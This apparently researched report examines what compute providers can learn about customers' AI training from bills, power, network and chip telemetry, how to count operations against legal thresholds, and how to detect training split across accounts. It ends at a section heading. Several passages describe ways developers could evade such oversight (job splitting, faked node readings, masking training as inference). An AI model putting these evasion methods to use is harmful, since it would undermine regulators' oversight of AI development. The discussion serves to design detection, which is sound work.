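# What Compute Providers Can Infer About Customers' AI Workloads, and What Know-Your-Customer Terms Could Add

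## What a compute provider sells and what it can see

A compute provider rents out computing hardware on which customers run their own software. The most important hardware for AI is the accelerator, a chip built for the enormous matrix multiplications that AI models consist of. The best-known accelerators are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest providers, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius specialise in renting out GPUs. AI developers often rent because data centres are expensive to build and large operators can run them more cheaply.

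A good deal of AI development runs on rented compute, so the provider can observe some of it. The provider knows which machines a customer ordered, bills for the hours, and monitors the machines to prevent overheating and failure. It does not normally read the customer's code, training data or prompts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the founding proposal for using the provider's position in regulation. One of its models is the bank, which has to identify its customers, keep records and act against illicit flows of money. The paper argues that a compute provider could likewise secure the systems it hosts, keep records, check what customers claim about their work, and cut off those who break the rules.

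The proposal rests on a narrower technical claim. Heim and colleagues held that providers can probably determine the type of a workload (a computing job) and the amount of computing it used from non-confidential information, most of which they already have. They concluded that a provider would currently have to look at the code or the data itself to learn finer details, such as which dataset a customer trained on.

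### Ways of renting a machine

What a provider can see depends first on who controls the software on the machine.

With a virtual machine, the provider runs a program called a hypervisor on the physical server, and the customer gets what behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Several customers may share an ordinary cloud server this way, but GPU rental tends to work differently. The provider can assign whole GPUs to one virtual machine, an arrangement called pass-through, and then only the driver software inside that virtual machine communicates with them. *TAPAS* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPU virtual machines at Azure occupy a full server and that over 60 percent of them run for more than two weeks. A server's power and heat readings therefore usually reflect one customer's use for a long stretch, which makes them easy to attribute.

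Providers rent out bare-metal servers without a hypervisor. The customer is responsible for all the software, from the operating system up, while the provider runs the building, power supply and network. CoreWeave promotes this on its *Bare Metal Servers* page, arguing that most generative AI work doesn't need virtualisation. The choice is partly a matter of preference, since Nebius and Crusoe also rent out whole machines but virtualise them, according to *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' review of GPU clouds.

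In a managed service, the provider also runs some of the software. It may run only the scheduler that assigns the customer's jobs to machines (commonly Kubernetes). Or it may run the AI model too, so that the customer only sends requests. In that case, Azure's software decides which server answers each request, and Stojkovic and colleagues propose letting it switch to a smaller model when power or cooling runs short. They call these machines transparent to the provider and rented virtual machines "opaque", because a customer can run anything on a rented machine.

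A company that hosts a model and receives the prompts can read what users asked and what the model answered, while a provider that rents servers to that company sees only that the machines are busy. Heim and colleagues exclude ready-made model services from their definition of a compute provider, which makes sense because a firm that handles the prompts has little need to guess at their nature from electricity use.

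### What training looks like from outside the code

Accelerators work in groups. A node is a single server, typically with eight GPUs, and a cluster is a set of nodes on a fast network that can work on one job together. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 54 days.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in repeated steps. In each step, the chips first run a batch of examples through the model and measure the error in its outputs (the forward pass). They then work back through the layers to compute a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change to that weight would alter the error (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Different groups of chips have usually processed different examples, so they exchange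 and combine their gradients. Finally, an algorithm called the optimizer updates the weights.

Large jobs also split the model itself across GPUs. Engineers can place successive layers on different GPUs, which pass intermediate results forward and gradients back (pipeline parallelism). They can also divide a single operation among GPUs (tensor parallelism), though this needs so much communication that they typically keep it inside one node.

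Inference, or running a finished model, needs only the forward pass, so there is no backward pass, exchange of gradients or weight update. A language model processes the whole prompt at once and then generates its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. An outside observer looks for these differences between training and inference. Training tends to keep the chips evenly busy and to end each step with a burst of traffic between nodes, while the load from inference tends to vary with demand. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) also found the weight update particularly recognisable in the power draw of a single GPU.

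Jiang and colleagues, from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, showed how much of this loop a provider can recover from network records alone. Their motive was commercial. Network congestion is a leading cause of slowdowns in training jobs, and tenants don't tell the provider how they have set up their jobs. But data centre switches can log each flow of data, including its start time, source, destination, size and duration. The team's system, LLMPrism, uses these logs and ignores the content of the data.

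The system first groups GPUs that exchange traffic. It then merges groups that sit on the same set of servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches a switch. It separated 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs using one minute of logs, and the tenants, who belonged to the same company, confirmed the result. Next, it uses the gaps between flows to find the boundaries between steps, and sorts the flows by size. Pipeline transfers within a step are all the same size, whereas gradient exchanges break up into flows of varying size. The system correctly labelled every communicating pair of GPUs in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each. In another test job, its reconstructed timeline was within 0.3 percent of the one that profiling software recorded on the machines.

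LLMPrism inferred this much without access to the inside of any server. But the platform exists for training, so LLMPrism only had to distinguish training jobs from each other, not from other kinds of work, and nobody was trying to fool it.

### Five kinds of data

Heim and colleagues sorted what a provider might examine into five kinds. They relied on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews from late 2023 and early 2024.

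| Kind of data | Did providers collect it in 2024? | What it can show | How easily a customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information: name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Who the customer is | Easily, for much of it |
| Billing records: hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Upper limit on the amount of computing; a rough idea of its type | Very hard or impossible |
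| Cluster-level readings: power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Type and amount | Possible by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level readings: how busy the accelerator's cores and memory are | Some providers did | Type and amount | Possible by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| The workload itself: code, data, training settings | No, by design | Type and amount, plus details such as the dataset | Unclear; depends on how a provider would check it |

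The last column combines two ways a customer can mislead the provider. One is to change the work so that it gives off different signals, for instance by using the chips less efficiently. This raises the customer's costs, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the increase might be prohibitive for a training run that already costs tens of millions of dollars. The other is to falsify the readings without changing the work. This is hard to do with cluster-level data, because the provider owns the power meters and network switches that collect it. Node-level data usually comes from driver software on the node, and whoever controls the operating system can interfere with it. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator can fake or replay the readings NVIDIA's chips report about themselves. The table rates cluster-level and node-level data the same, which seems too favorable to node-level data when the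 customer controls all the software on the machine.

Providers' documentation from 2026 mostly matches the table, though providers differ most on the node-level row. By default, AWS offers customers little data about the GPU. The built-in metrics listed in AWS's *Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2)* page cover the ordinary processor, disks, network traffic and status checks. To get GPU readings, customers must configure a monitoring agent inside the rented machine, which also needs an NVIDIA driver, according to AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*. AWS has gone further on one managed service, where *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026) announced readings of GPU utilisation, memory, temperature and hardware health once the customer turns them on.

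The GPU specialists collect more from the start. CoreWeave installs NVIDIA's chip-monitoring tool on all servers in its managed Kubernetes service and runs the platform that stores the results. Its dashboard for a single node includes operating-system events, GPU temperatures and the job queue. CoreWeave's *More visibility, fewer issues* also describes live data on traffic between each node and outside internet addresses. Crusoe's *CMK Telemetry* describes GPU, processor, memory and network readings taken every 60 seconds on managed clusters and kept for 30 days. NVIDIA itself now offers a fleet-monitoring service, and its *Data Collection Rationale* describes an agent that gathers a description of each enrolled machine and then keeps collecting readings.

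Most of these pages describe what customers can look at, and a provider may well log more for its own use. Azure is the best-documented example. Stojkovic and colleagues had ten-minute averages of the temperature and power of individual components, including GPUs, for a sample of data centres with tens of thousands of GPUs. Azure could not see what customers were running on its "opaque" machines, which sit in such data centres alongside the managed ones, but it could estimate how heavily they would use them. The researchers could predict the power draw of a customer's virtual machines from its past use, with an error below 10 percent in more than three quarters of the machine-hours.

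A training step often lasts seconds, so a reading every minute, let alone a ten-minute average, can show a steady load but not the repeating pattern of the steps. A run as long as Llama 3's would also outlast Crusoe's 30-day record, so its early data would be lost unless someone exported it during the run.

### From virtual machine to confidential computing

On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor can technically read the customer's memory, including GPU memory, but policy and contracts restrict this access. Under the usual terms, as Heim and colleagues describe them, providers don't access customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or comply with the law. Detailed GPU readings can be harder to get than the hypervisor's access suggests, because with pass-through the GPU driver runs in the customer's virtual machine. Patel, Gong and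 colleagues found in *Towards Improved Power Management in Cloud GPUs* that the GPU management tools available at the time offered only limited monitoring under virtualisation.

Bare metal has no hypervisor, so the provider loses the view into memory that one would give. Heim and colleagues rate two node-level signals as difficult to collect there: accelerator utilisation and performance counters (the chip's running tallies of the operations it has carried out). The provider can still see the order, the hours, the power entering the server and the traffic through the switches. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small second computer with its own network connection. Technicians can use it to read temperatures and sometimes performance counters without going through the customer's operating system.

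CoreWeave rents out bare metal but still sees more inside a node than AWS does through its default metrics, because CoreWeave runs the scheduler and the monitoring tool. A tenant that takes an empty server and installs all the software itself reveals much less.

Confidential computing is a hardware protection that hides most of what a provider could otherwise still see inside the server, by keeping a customer's code and data unreadable to the provider while they are in use. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how it works on NVIDIA's data-centre chips. The main processor shields the virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor, and the GPU encrypts its traffic with that processor, using keys the hypervisor cannot access. The GPU also switches off its performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing,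 so a provider cannot use them for that purpose either. The management controller receives only anonymous information about the card's health.

The slowdown is unlikely to deter customers. NVIDIA measured it at 3.6 to 4.1 percent in three of its test settings on a recent server running a model with 397 billion parameters.

The provider can still see signals that arise outside the protected area. According to NVIDIA, the host machine issues the command that turns on confidential mode, so the provider can know which machines use it. The provider can also cut their power or network connection at any time. It still has the bill and the power meter, and it still runs the network switches. Encryption hides a message's content but not its size, its timing or the two machines at either end. Jiang and colleagues did not test LLMPrism on confidential machines, but their method never used message content,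 so there is some reason to expect it to work there too.

### When the provider and the developer are the same company

An independent provider has no particular reason to help a customer conceal its work, beyond wanting to keep the business. But much of the most advanced AI development doesn't rely on independent providers. Google builds its own data centres, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues pointed to the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They wrote that a provider and customer who both profit from rapid progress have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They suggested whistleblower schemes, direct inspection by regulators, and rules to keep providers independent of their customers, possibly as a condition for a licence or for access to the newest chips.

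The technical problem changes too. A tenant that hides work from its provider does not control the meters and switches, but an operator that hides work from a regulator owns every instrument in the building and can edit the logs before anyone else sees them.

Researchers have looked for measurements that an operator cannot easily fake. Gargiulo and Kulp present power draw as a measurement that needs no cooperation from the operator, although someone still has to get a probe close to the machine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. It proposes giving the GPU calculations and timing them, since a GPU busy with other work will respond more slowly.

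Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the hardest case for verification, in which governments check on each other and the cheater has a state's resources. They thought it would probably be difficult in this case to classify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power, but that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. Unlike a provider checking its own dashboards, their approach would have inspectors count chips and install cameras, governments track chips along the supply chain, and staff report violations through protected channels.

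An independent provider might want to know four things about a customer: how much computing it uses, what type of work it runs, for what purpose, and for whom. Billing records set an upper limit on the amount, and customers can hardly tamper with them. The provider has to infer the type of work from power, traffic and chip readings. None of these data may reveal the purpose, because a firm that fine-tunes a model for customer service and one that fine-tunes it for fraud can use the same machines in the same way. To identify whom the work is for, the provider starts with a name, an address and a payment card, which are the easiest of all its data to fake.

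## Measuring how much computing a customer uses, including work split between accounts

Of the four things a provider might want to know about a customer, the amount of computing is the easiest to establish. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many arithmetic operations (single additions or multiplications) a customer has run, or could have run, on a particular set of machines. California and the European Union place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of operations to train. Developers who want to avoid those duties have a reason to split a large job between accounts or providers, so that no single bill looks large enough to suggest that the duties apply.

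### Two ways to count

The theoretical estimate needs little more than the bill. The provider multiplies four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach. It is usually well below 100 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The provider's billing records show which chips the customer used and for how long, to the second or hour for machines rented on demand and to the day or month for reserved ones. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, so the provider has to guess only the utilisation.

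The empirical estimate replaces the guess with measurements. Performance counters, which are tallies kept by the chip itself, come closest to a direct count of the arithmetic done. A provider without access to them can measure how fast data moves in and out of the chip's memory and estimate how much arithmetic that flow could support. Power draw is a rougher guide. A working chip draws far more power than an idle one, but power does not rise in proportion to arithmetic, so the provider would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip.

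These readings are easy to misinterpret. NVIDIA's standard utilisation figure is the share of time the chip was running any program, so the figure can be 100 percent while the chip does a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. Heim and colleagues describe multiplying core utilisation and time in use by each core's peak capacity, but using NVIDIA's standard figure for utilisation would make the result too high. Training software also sometimes discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, so even an exact count of executed operations can exceed the number needed to train the model.

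The theoretical estimate is less precise but much harder to defeat, because neither falsified readings nor confidential mode changes the number of chips on the customer's bill.

### Why the total is an upper bound

Both estimates cover everything a customer ran. Heim and colleagues describe the total as a budget, which the customer can use for one large training run, many small ones, or serving a finished model to users, or leave unused. No single job can have used more than the total, so if the total is below a legal threshold, the provider can conclude that no job on those machines crossed it, without knowing what ran.

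A company could use several times the threshold in a year without training any single model above it. For a large AI company, total computing is therefore a very loose upper bound on the computing used to train any one model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that inference took 44 percent of OpenAI's computing, and the rest had to cover experiments as well as finished models.

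A provider can tighten the bound somewhat by counting each connected cluster separately, because two nodes with no fast connection between them normally cannot work on the same training job.

Scher and Thiergart use the same bound in the other direction. In their scheme, a data centre's operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors check the entries, for instance by re-running parts of some declared jobs. The operator must then show that the chip-hours it cannot account for are too few for a forbidden training run. The scheme needs far more access to customers' work than a cloud provider has, because someone has to re-run the code on computers that both sides trust.

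Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies keep such records themselves. Each entry would give the GPU-hours a workload used, with details such as its type and the kind of chip. Counting GPU-hours doesn't require guessing utilisation, but a new chip does much more arithmetic in an hour than an old one, so a total has to weight the hours by chip type. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic method too easily for it to verify a slowdown in AI development. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even against companies with strong reasons to cheat.

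### What 10^26 operations takes

The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 NVIDIA H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation to reach it.

The answer depends on the chip's peak speed. NVIDIA rates the server version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

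60,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

This overshoots the threshold by more than half. Dividing 10^26 by what one chip can do in the same period gives the number of chips actually needed:

10^26 ÷ ((989 × 10^12) × 7,776,000 × 0.34) ≈ 38,000

The figure of 60,000 would fit either a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second or a utilisation of about 22 percent. The difference hardly matters for a rough sense of scale, but a provider that uses the figure to decide which customers to examine could miss one that crosses the threshold with 45,000 H100s over 90 days.

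| Operations | H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation | H100s for 90 days at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 380 | 130 |
| 10^25 | 3,800 | 1,300 |
| 10^26 | 38,000 | 13,000 |
| 10^27 | 380,000 | 130,000 |

A strict upper bound has to assume that chips run at full speed, which no real training run reaches. Over 90 days, a provider can rule out a run of 10^26 operations from the bill alone if the customer has fewer than 13,000 H100s, and should consider one quite possible if the customer has more than 38,000. Between those numbers, it would need measurements. The bill would also have been enough to rule out a run of that size on the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 405B, because they could have carried out at most about 7.6 × 10^25 operations in 54 days.

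Even the strict bound depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using 8-bit numbers would halve the figures in the table's last column. California's law counts every integer or floating-point operation equally.

### What a threshold still catches

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in the United States, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets additional requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. La Nación's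 *Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Illinois and New York have similar laws. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

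These duties fall on developers, who count their own operations. A provider's estimate would serve as an outside check.

Such thresholds rest on the idea that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, tend to appear first in the models that take the most computing to train. A threshold set just above existing models would then cover the next generation and exempt everyone else. This reasoning has held up poorly. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to an OpenAI proposal for common limits on AI development with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The article disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform*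 (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's remark that many used "considerably less" and relays a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

One cause is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate held and a model took 10^26 operations today, matching its performance would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The number of H100s needed would fall from 38,000 to about 6,400 and then to about 1,060. At an older estimate of threefold a year, it would fall to about 4,200 in two years.

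The amount of computing used is also a poor guide to which of two models is more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a very large pretrained model (pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology site, gives Kaplan's comparison of it with OpenAI's o3. After pretraining, o3 predicted text less well than GPT-4.5, but with much more reinforcement learning it scored 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. The later GPT-5 used less pretraining than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's estimate in Transformer.

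According to backslashN, all this is very bad news for international agreements that rely on tracking large clusters, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train a dangerous model, if they aren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, so the largest could have used more.

Nesov's point matters in law, because under SB 53 a single model over the threshold makes its maker a frontier developer. But it does little to answer the worry about small clusters. A better answer is that Kaplan's figures are for finished models, while a provider sees a customer's total computing. A leading developer also runs many experiments and serves its models to millions of people. Its total is probably far above 10^26 operations even when no single model exceeds that, so a threshold on totals would still identify it. Such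 a threshold would be much worse at identifying an imitator, who can skip most of the experiments and rent computing only for the final run. It would also miss small jobs that do harm, such as stripping the safety training from a model with public weights, which takes very little computing.

Regulators could lower the threshold, but providers would then have to consider smaller customers. As the table shows, a threshold of 10^25 operations means considering customers with 3,800 H100s, and 10^24 means considering those with 380. Regulators could also use a criterion other than size. In November 2026 California's governor released recommendations that include independent testing throughout training and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).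 To enforce such a cap, the state would have to know what the computing is for, which it cannot learn from a count of operations.

### Splitting a job to stay under the line

Banks have to report large cash transactions, and some customers split a large sum into smaller ones to avoid the report. Bank regulators call this structuring. Compute structuring means splitting a large training run into smaller pieces for the same purpose. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) is the most developed proposal for detecting it.

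Seferis and Fist distinguish three forms of evasion. In the sequential form, one job trains a model part of the way and the next job continues from the partly trained weights, possibly under another account or at another provider. They consider this the simplest and cheapest form because the training hardly changes. In the parallel form, several accounts or providers each run part of the same training job at the same time and exchange updates. In the third form, which they call masking, a customer tries to make training look like another workload, such as inference or a weather simulation.

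Heim and colleagues argued earlier that a well-placed threshold would make splitting impractical. They expected each new generation of models to take about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it, and each share would still be an enormous job. The argument holds for a model that needs 10^27 operations. But a developer whose model needs 1.2 × 10^26 only has to split the work in two, and Kaplan's figures suggest that frontier models are now closer to the second case.

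A provider can deal fairly easily with work split between accounts in its own data centres, because it sees all the accounts. Work that a customer spreads over several providers is harder to deal with, because each provider sees only part of it.

### How the detection works

Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms. The first sorts individual jobs, and the second adds them up for each customer.

For each job, the provider looks up who the customer is and asks what the job is for. If the customer declares it as training, the algorithm accepts that. Otherwise it compares three numbers with thresholds:

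- the total operations (threshold C)
- the rate, meaning operations per second (threshold R)
- the bandwidth between nodes, meaning how much data they can exchange per second (threshold B)

A job that reaches all three thresholds is classed as training, and a job that reaches one or two is classed as potentially training. Only a job below all three is cleared. The algorithm applies the thresholds whatever the customer declares, so a false declaration gains the customer nothing. Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at about 10^24 at this stage, a hundredth of the legal threshold, to avoid missing the parts of a split job.

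The second algorithm takes all of one customer's jobs that the first did not clear. For every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest, it separately adds up the computing used by jobs that ran one after another, jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data (threshold D), and mixtures of the two. If any sum reaches the legal total, or the combined rate reaches R, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

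C is now the full legal threshold, such as 10^26. The rate threshold R should be low enough that a customer who stays below it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and that a model which took three years or more would be obsolete by the time it was finished. To set D, they multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe.

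The rate threshold matters most. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, which roughly 3,100 H100s deliver at 34 percent utilisation. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Seferis and Fist need a threshold roughly a hundredth of that.

### Four jobs under one owner

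Suppose one company owns four accounts, and each account runs a training job of 3 × 10^25 operations. Each job takes about 11,500 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. No single job crosses 10^26 operations, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26.

If the jobs run one after another, the running total passes 10^26 a third of the way through the last one, around day 300. The rate test flags the company much earlier. Each job runs at about 3.9 × 10^18 operations per second, more than three times R, so the first job alone puts the company on the inspection list before it has split any work. At that point the flag shows only that the company has enough chips to reach 10^26 operations within a year.

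If the four jobs run at the same time, the company uses about 46,000 H100s for 90 days. The algorithm adds the jobs together only if they exchange a lot of data. This is sensible, because a company that trains four separate models on four accounts has not evaded anything. Each job exceeds R on its own, so the company goes on the list either way.

The rate test comes first because, if R equals the legal total divided by three years, any set of jobs that reaches the total within three years must have exceeded R on average. Within that period, checking the total catches no one the rate test would miss. The rate test also catches customers who are nowhere near the total. Read literally, the algorithm would flag someone who rents 3,200 H100s for a single day, which is about a thousandth of 10^26 operations.

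The bandwidth threshold, B, creates a similar problem in the first algorithm. Seferis and Fist tie B to the speed of state-of-the-art GPU connections, but providers commonly sell large clusters with connections that fast. Because the algorithm classifies a job as potentially training if it reaches any one threshold, it would include almost every customer with a modern cluster, even those who only serve finished models.

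The sums also include unrelated work, because the algorithm adds up jobs that ran in sequence without checking whether they are connected. A hundred separate jobs of 10^24 operations count the same as one job cut into a hundred pieces. A research institute that keeps a large cluster busy with small projects would exceed the threshold, although SB 53 counts operations per model, not per customer. The algorithm leaves out the check because connections between jobs are hard to detect. A customer who continues a training run elsewhere has to move the partly trained model only once. For a model of 400 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, that is about 800 gigabytes, and many honest customers upload larger datasets.

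Seferis and Fist deliberately accept false alarms because they would rather have inspectors look at a harmless job than miss a dangerous one. They expect the burden to stay low because very few companies can pay for frontier training. That reasoning would hold for a test that flagged only frontier-sized customers, but it is less convincing for one with a threshold as low as 3,100 H100s.

A small fix would be to require a minimum total as well as the rate, say a tenth of the legal threshold. The customer with 3,200 chips for a day would then no longer be on the list, but the company with four jobs would still be added on day 30 of its first job.

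### Do the premises hold?

Seferis and Fist openly state their method's assumptions. These are worth comparing with later developments, because the text mostly reflects the state of AI in 2024.

Seferis and Fist expected the cost of frontier hardware to keep the number of capable providers below ten, though they add that the exact figure is not important. Their estimate was already doubtful. Heim and colleagues' 2024 list of the most notable hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, had nine names, including Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Some of the nine, such as Apple and Meta, build mainly for themselves. But the list leaves out CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius, and SemiAnalysis reviewed 84 GPU clouds for *ClusterMAX 2.0*.

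Few of those 84 could rent out 38,000 H100s at once, so the premise is still roughly right for jobs of that size. It fails for the parts of a split job, which the method has to find. Many more companies can supply 3,800 H100s, and 380 is a small order. Newer hardware also weakens the premise, because the same job needs fewer chips. NVIDIA rates its B200 chip at about 2.25 quadrillion operations per second in the 16-bit format, so about 17,000 of them would do the work of 38,000 H100s. The more providers there are that can host a meaningful share of a job, the more of them have to take part in any exchange of records, because each one that stays out leaves a gap.

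**A shared customer identifier.** A provider can add up a customer's computing use only if it knows which jobs belong to that customer. Within one company, this requires good bookkeeping. To track customers across companies, Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body, using an identifier in place of the customer's legal name. They note that such reporting exists only in part so far.

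A useful record would have to contain the customer's identifier, the number and type of chips, the start and end times, the estimated operations, and the volume of traffic to outside addresses. The provider already has nearly all of this for billing and maintenance. The identifier is the difficult part, because every provider has to derive it from the same fact, such as a company registration number, or one customer will appear under a different code at each provider. Subsidiaries with separate registrations would still look unrelated unless the providers also knew the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the customer. If a customer uses a false identity, its total use can't be added up at all. Resellers also complicate the count, since a company that rents machines in bulk and rents them out again appears in the records as one very large customer.

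In the example of the four jobs, if the four providers keep their records to themselves, each sees only a customer with a job of 3 × 10^25 operations. With a shared identifier, the four jobs can be added together to give the total of 1.2 × 10^26. Better measurement inside one data centre cannot substitute for the shared identifier.

The obstacles are mainly commercial and political. Heim and colleagues warn that competitors who exchange details of their customers' training runs could violate antitrust law, and the records are also sensitive for the customers. With a central body, competitors would not have to exchange records directly, but the United States, the European Union and China would all have to accept it. Otherwise, a customer could run part of the work outside its jurisdiction. Seferis and Fist hope that providers might start voluntarily, but the incentive looks weak because a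 provider that reports its customers may lose them to one that does not.

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer trying to disguise a training job can add fake activity but cannot remove the real work. The job still needs the same operations, rate and bandwidth, so if it exceeds the thresholds, it will exceed them whatever fake activity the customer adds. This is the most attractive idea in their proposal, because the provider doesn't have to recognise the disguise.

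The argument is strong for total operations, because the provider computes the total from the bill and extra activity can only make the bill larger. It is weaker for readings from inside a node, which the customer may be able to falsify, so a provider should base these tests on the order, the power meter and the network switches.

The argument also depends on the training method staying the same. Without disguising anything, a customer can lower bandwidth by switching to a method that needs less communication, or lower total compute by switching to a more efficient one. Seferis and Fist recognise both possibilities as reasons to revise the thresholds regularly. Efficiency is improving by a factor of three to six each year, so an annual review might be too slow.

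A customer can also lower the rate by training more slowly, so the method relies on developers being unwilling to wait. A developer racing for the lead will not spend three years on one model, but someone who wants a particular dangerous capability might, if they do not care whether others have moved on. Better algorithms would also shorten the wait.

**Heavy data exchange between sites.** In ordinary parallel training, the gradients exchanged after each step contain about as much data as the model itself. Developers can train this way across several buildings. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in multiple data centres, connected by its own very fast network. A provider would find it hard to overlook that much traffic between two customers' accounts.

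Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges any data. Seferis and Fist discuss experiments that cut communication by a factor of about 500 in this way. They believe their method would still work, because even a thousandth of a frontier model's usual traffic would be a lot, the exchanges would come at regular intervals, and a normal training run has little reason to communicate with the outside world. The experiments were also small, with four servers of eight GPUs each and models of up to a billion parameters.

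The last reason has weakened since late 2024, when the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, and the model learned from a trillion tokens, so the run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations. The model was ten times the size of the earlier ones, but the run used less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations. It shows that the method works at a somewhat larger scale, but it is little evidence of whether the method would work at a scale a thousand times larger again.

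Reinforcement learning weakens the claim about outside traffic. In this stage, the model makes many attempts at tasks, some of which may involve tools or websites outside the cluster. The chips producing these attempts are running inference. They need updated weights from time to time but don't have to exchange gradients with each other. As developers put more of their computing into this stage, less of a training job fits Seferis and Fist's description.

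The paper describes one case in which its method fails completely, when parts of a model are trained with almost no data exchanged between them. Researchers have trained parts independently and joined them at the end, but only at small scale. If this worked for frontier models, the algorithm would detect no traffic between the parts and would treat them as unrelated jobs.

Scher and Thiergart take distributed training more seriously, partly because they are considering cheating by governments. They suggest that sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on a large training run. On the H100 figures above, eight such sites would reach 10^26 operations in about 90 days if the distance between them didn't slow the training. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

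They also propose limiting the traffic instead of measuring it. A data centre could group its chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to everything else. Text is small, so the chips could still answer users' requests, but the slow connections could not carry the gradients needed to train a model across sets. This would require physical access and continued monitoring, but not access to the customer's code. A compute provider could similarly give slow outside connections to customers who say they only need inference. This would not work for customers who openly train models, so the provider would still have to compare their records with those of other providers.

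## Telling training from other work by chip telemetry

A customer whose bill is large enough for a frontier training run may be using all of that computing to answer users' questions. To tell the two apart, a provider needs workload classification, which means inferring from signals what type of job is running. Heim and colleagues would first separate AI from other work, since graphics and scientific simulations also run on AI accelerators. They would then divide AI work into four stages: design (experiments with different models and datasets), training, enhancement (further training on a smaller dataset) and deployment. The main experiment since then uses only three labels: training, inference and everything else.

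The crudest way to classify a workload is by the customer's order alone. In 2024, a customer who asked for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. But a big inference service can use the same cluster, so the provider can use the order only to decide which customers to examine more closely. It usually does this with telemetry, the readings that a machine reports about itself.

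### Building and testing a classifier

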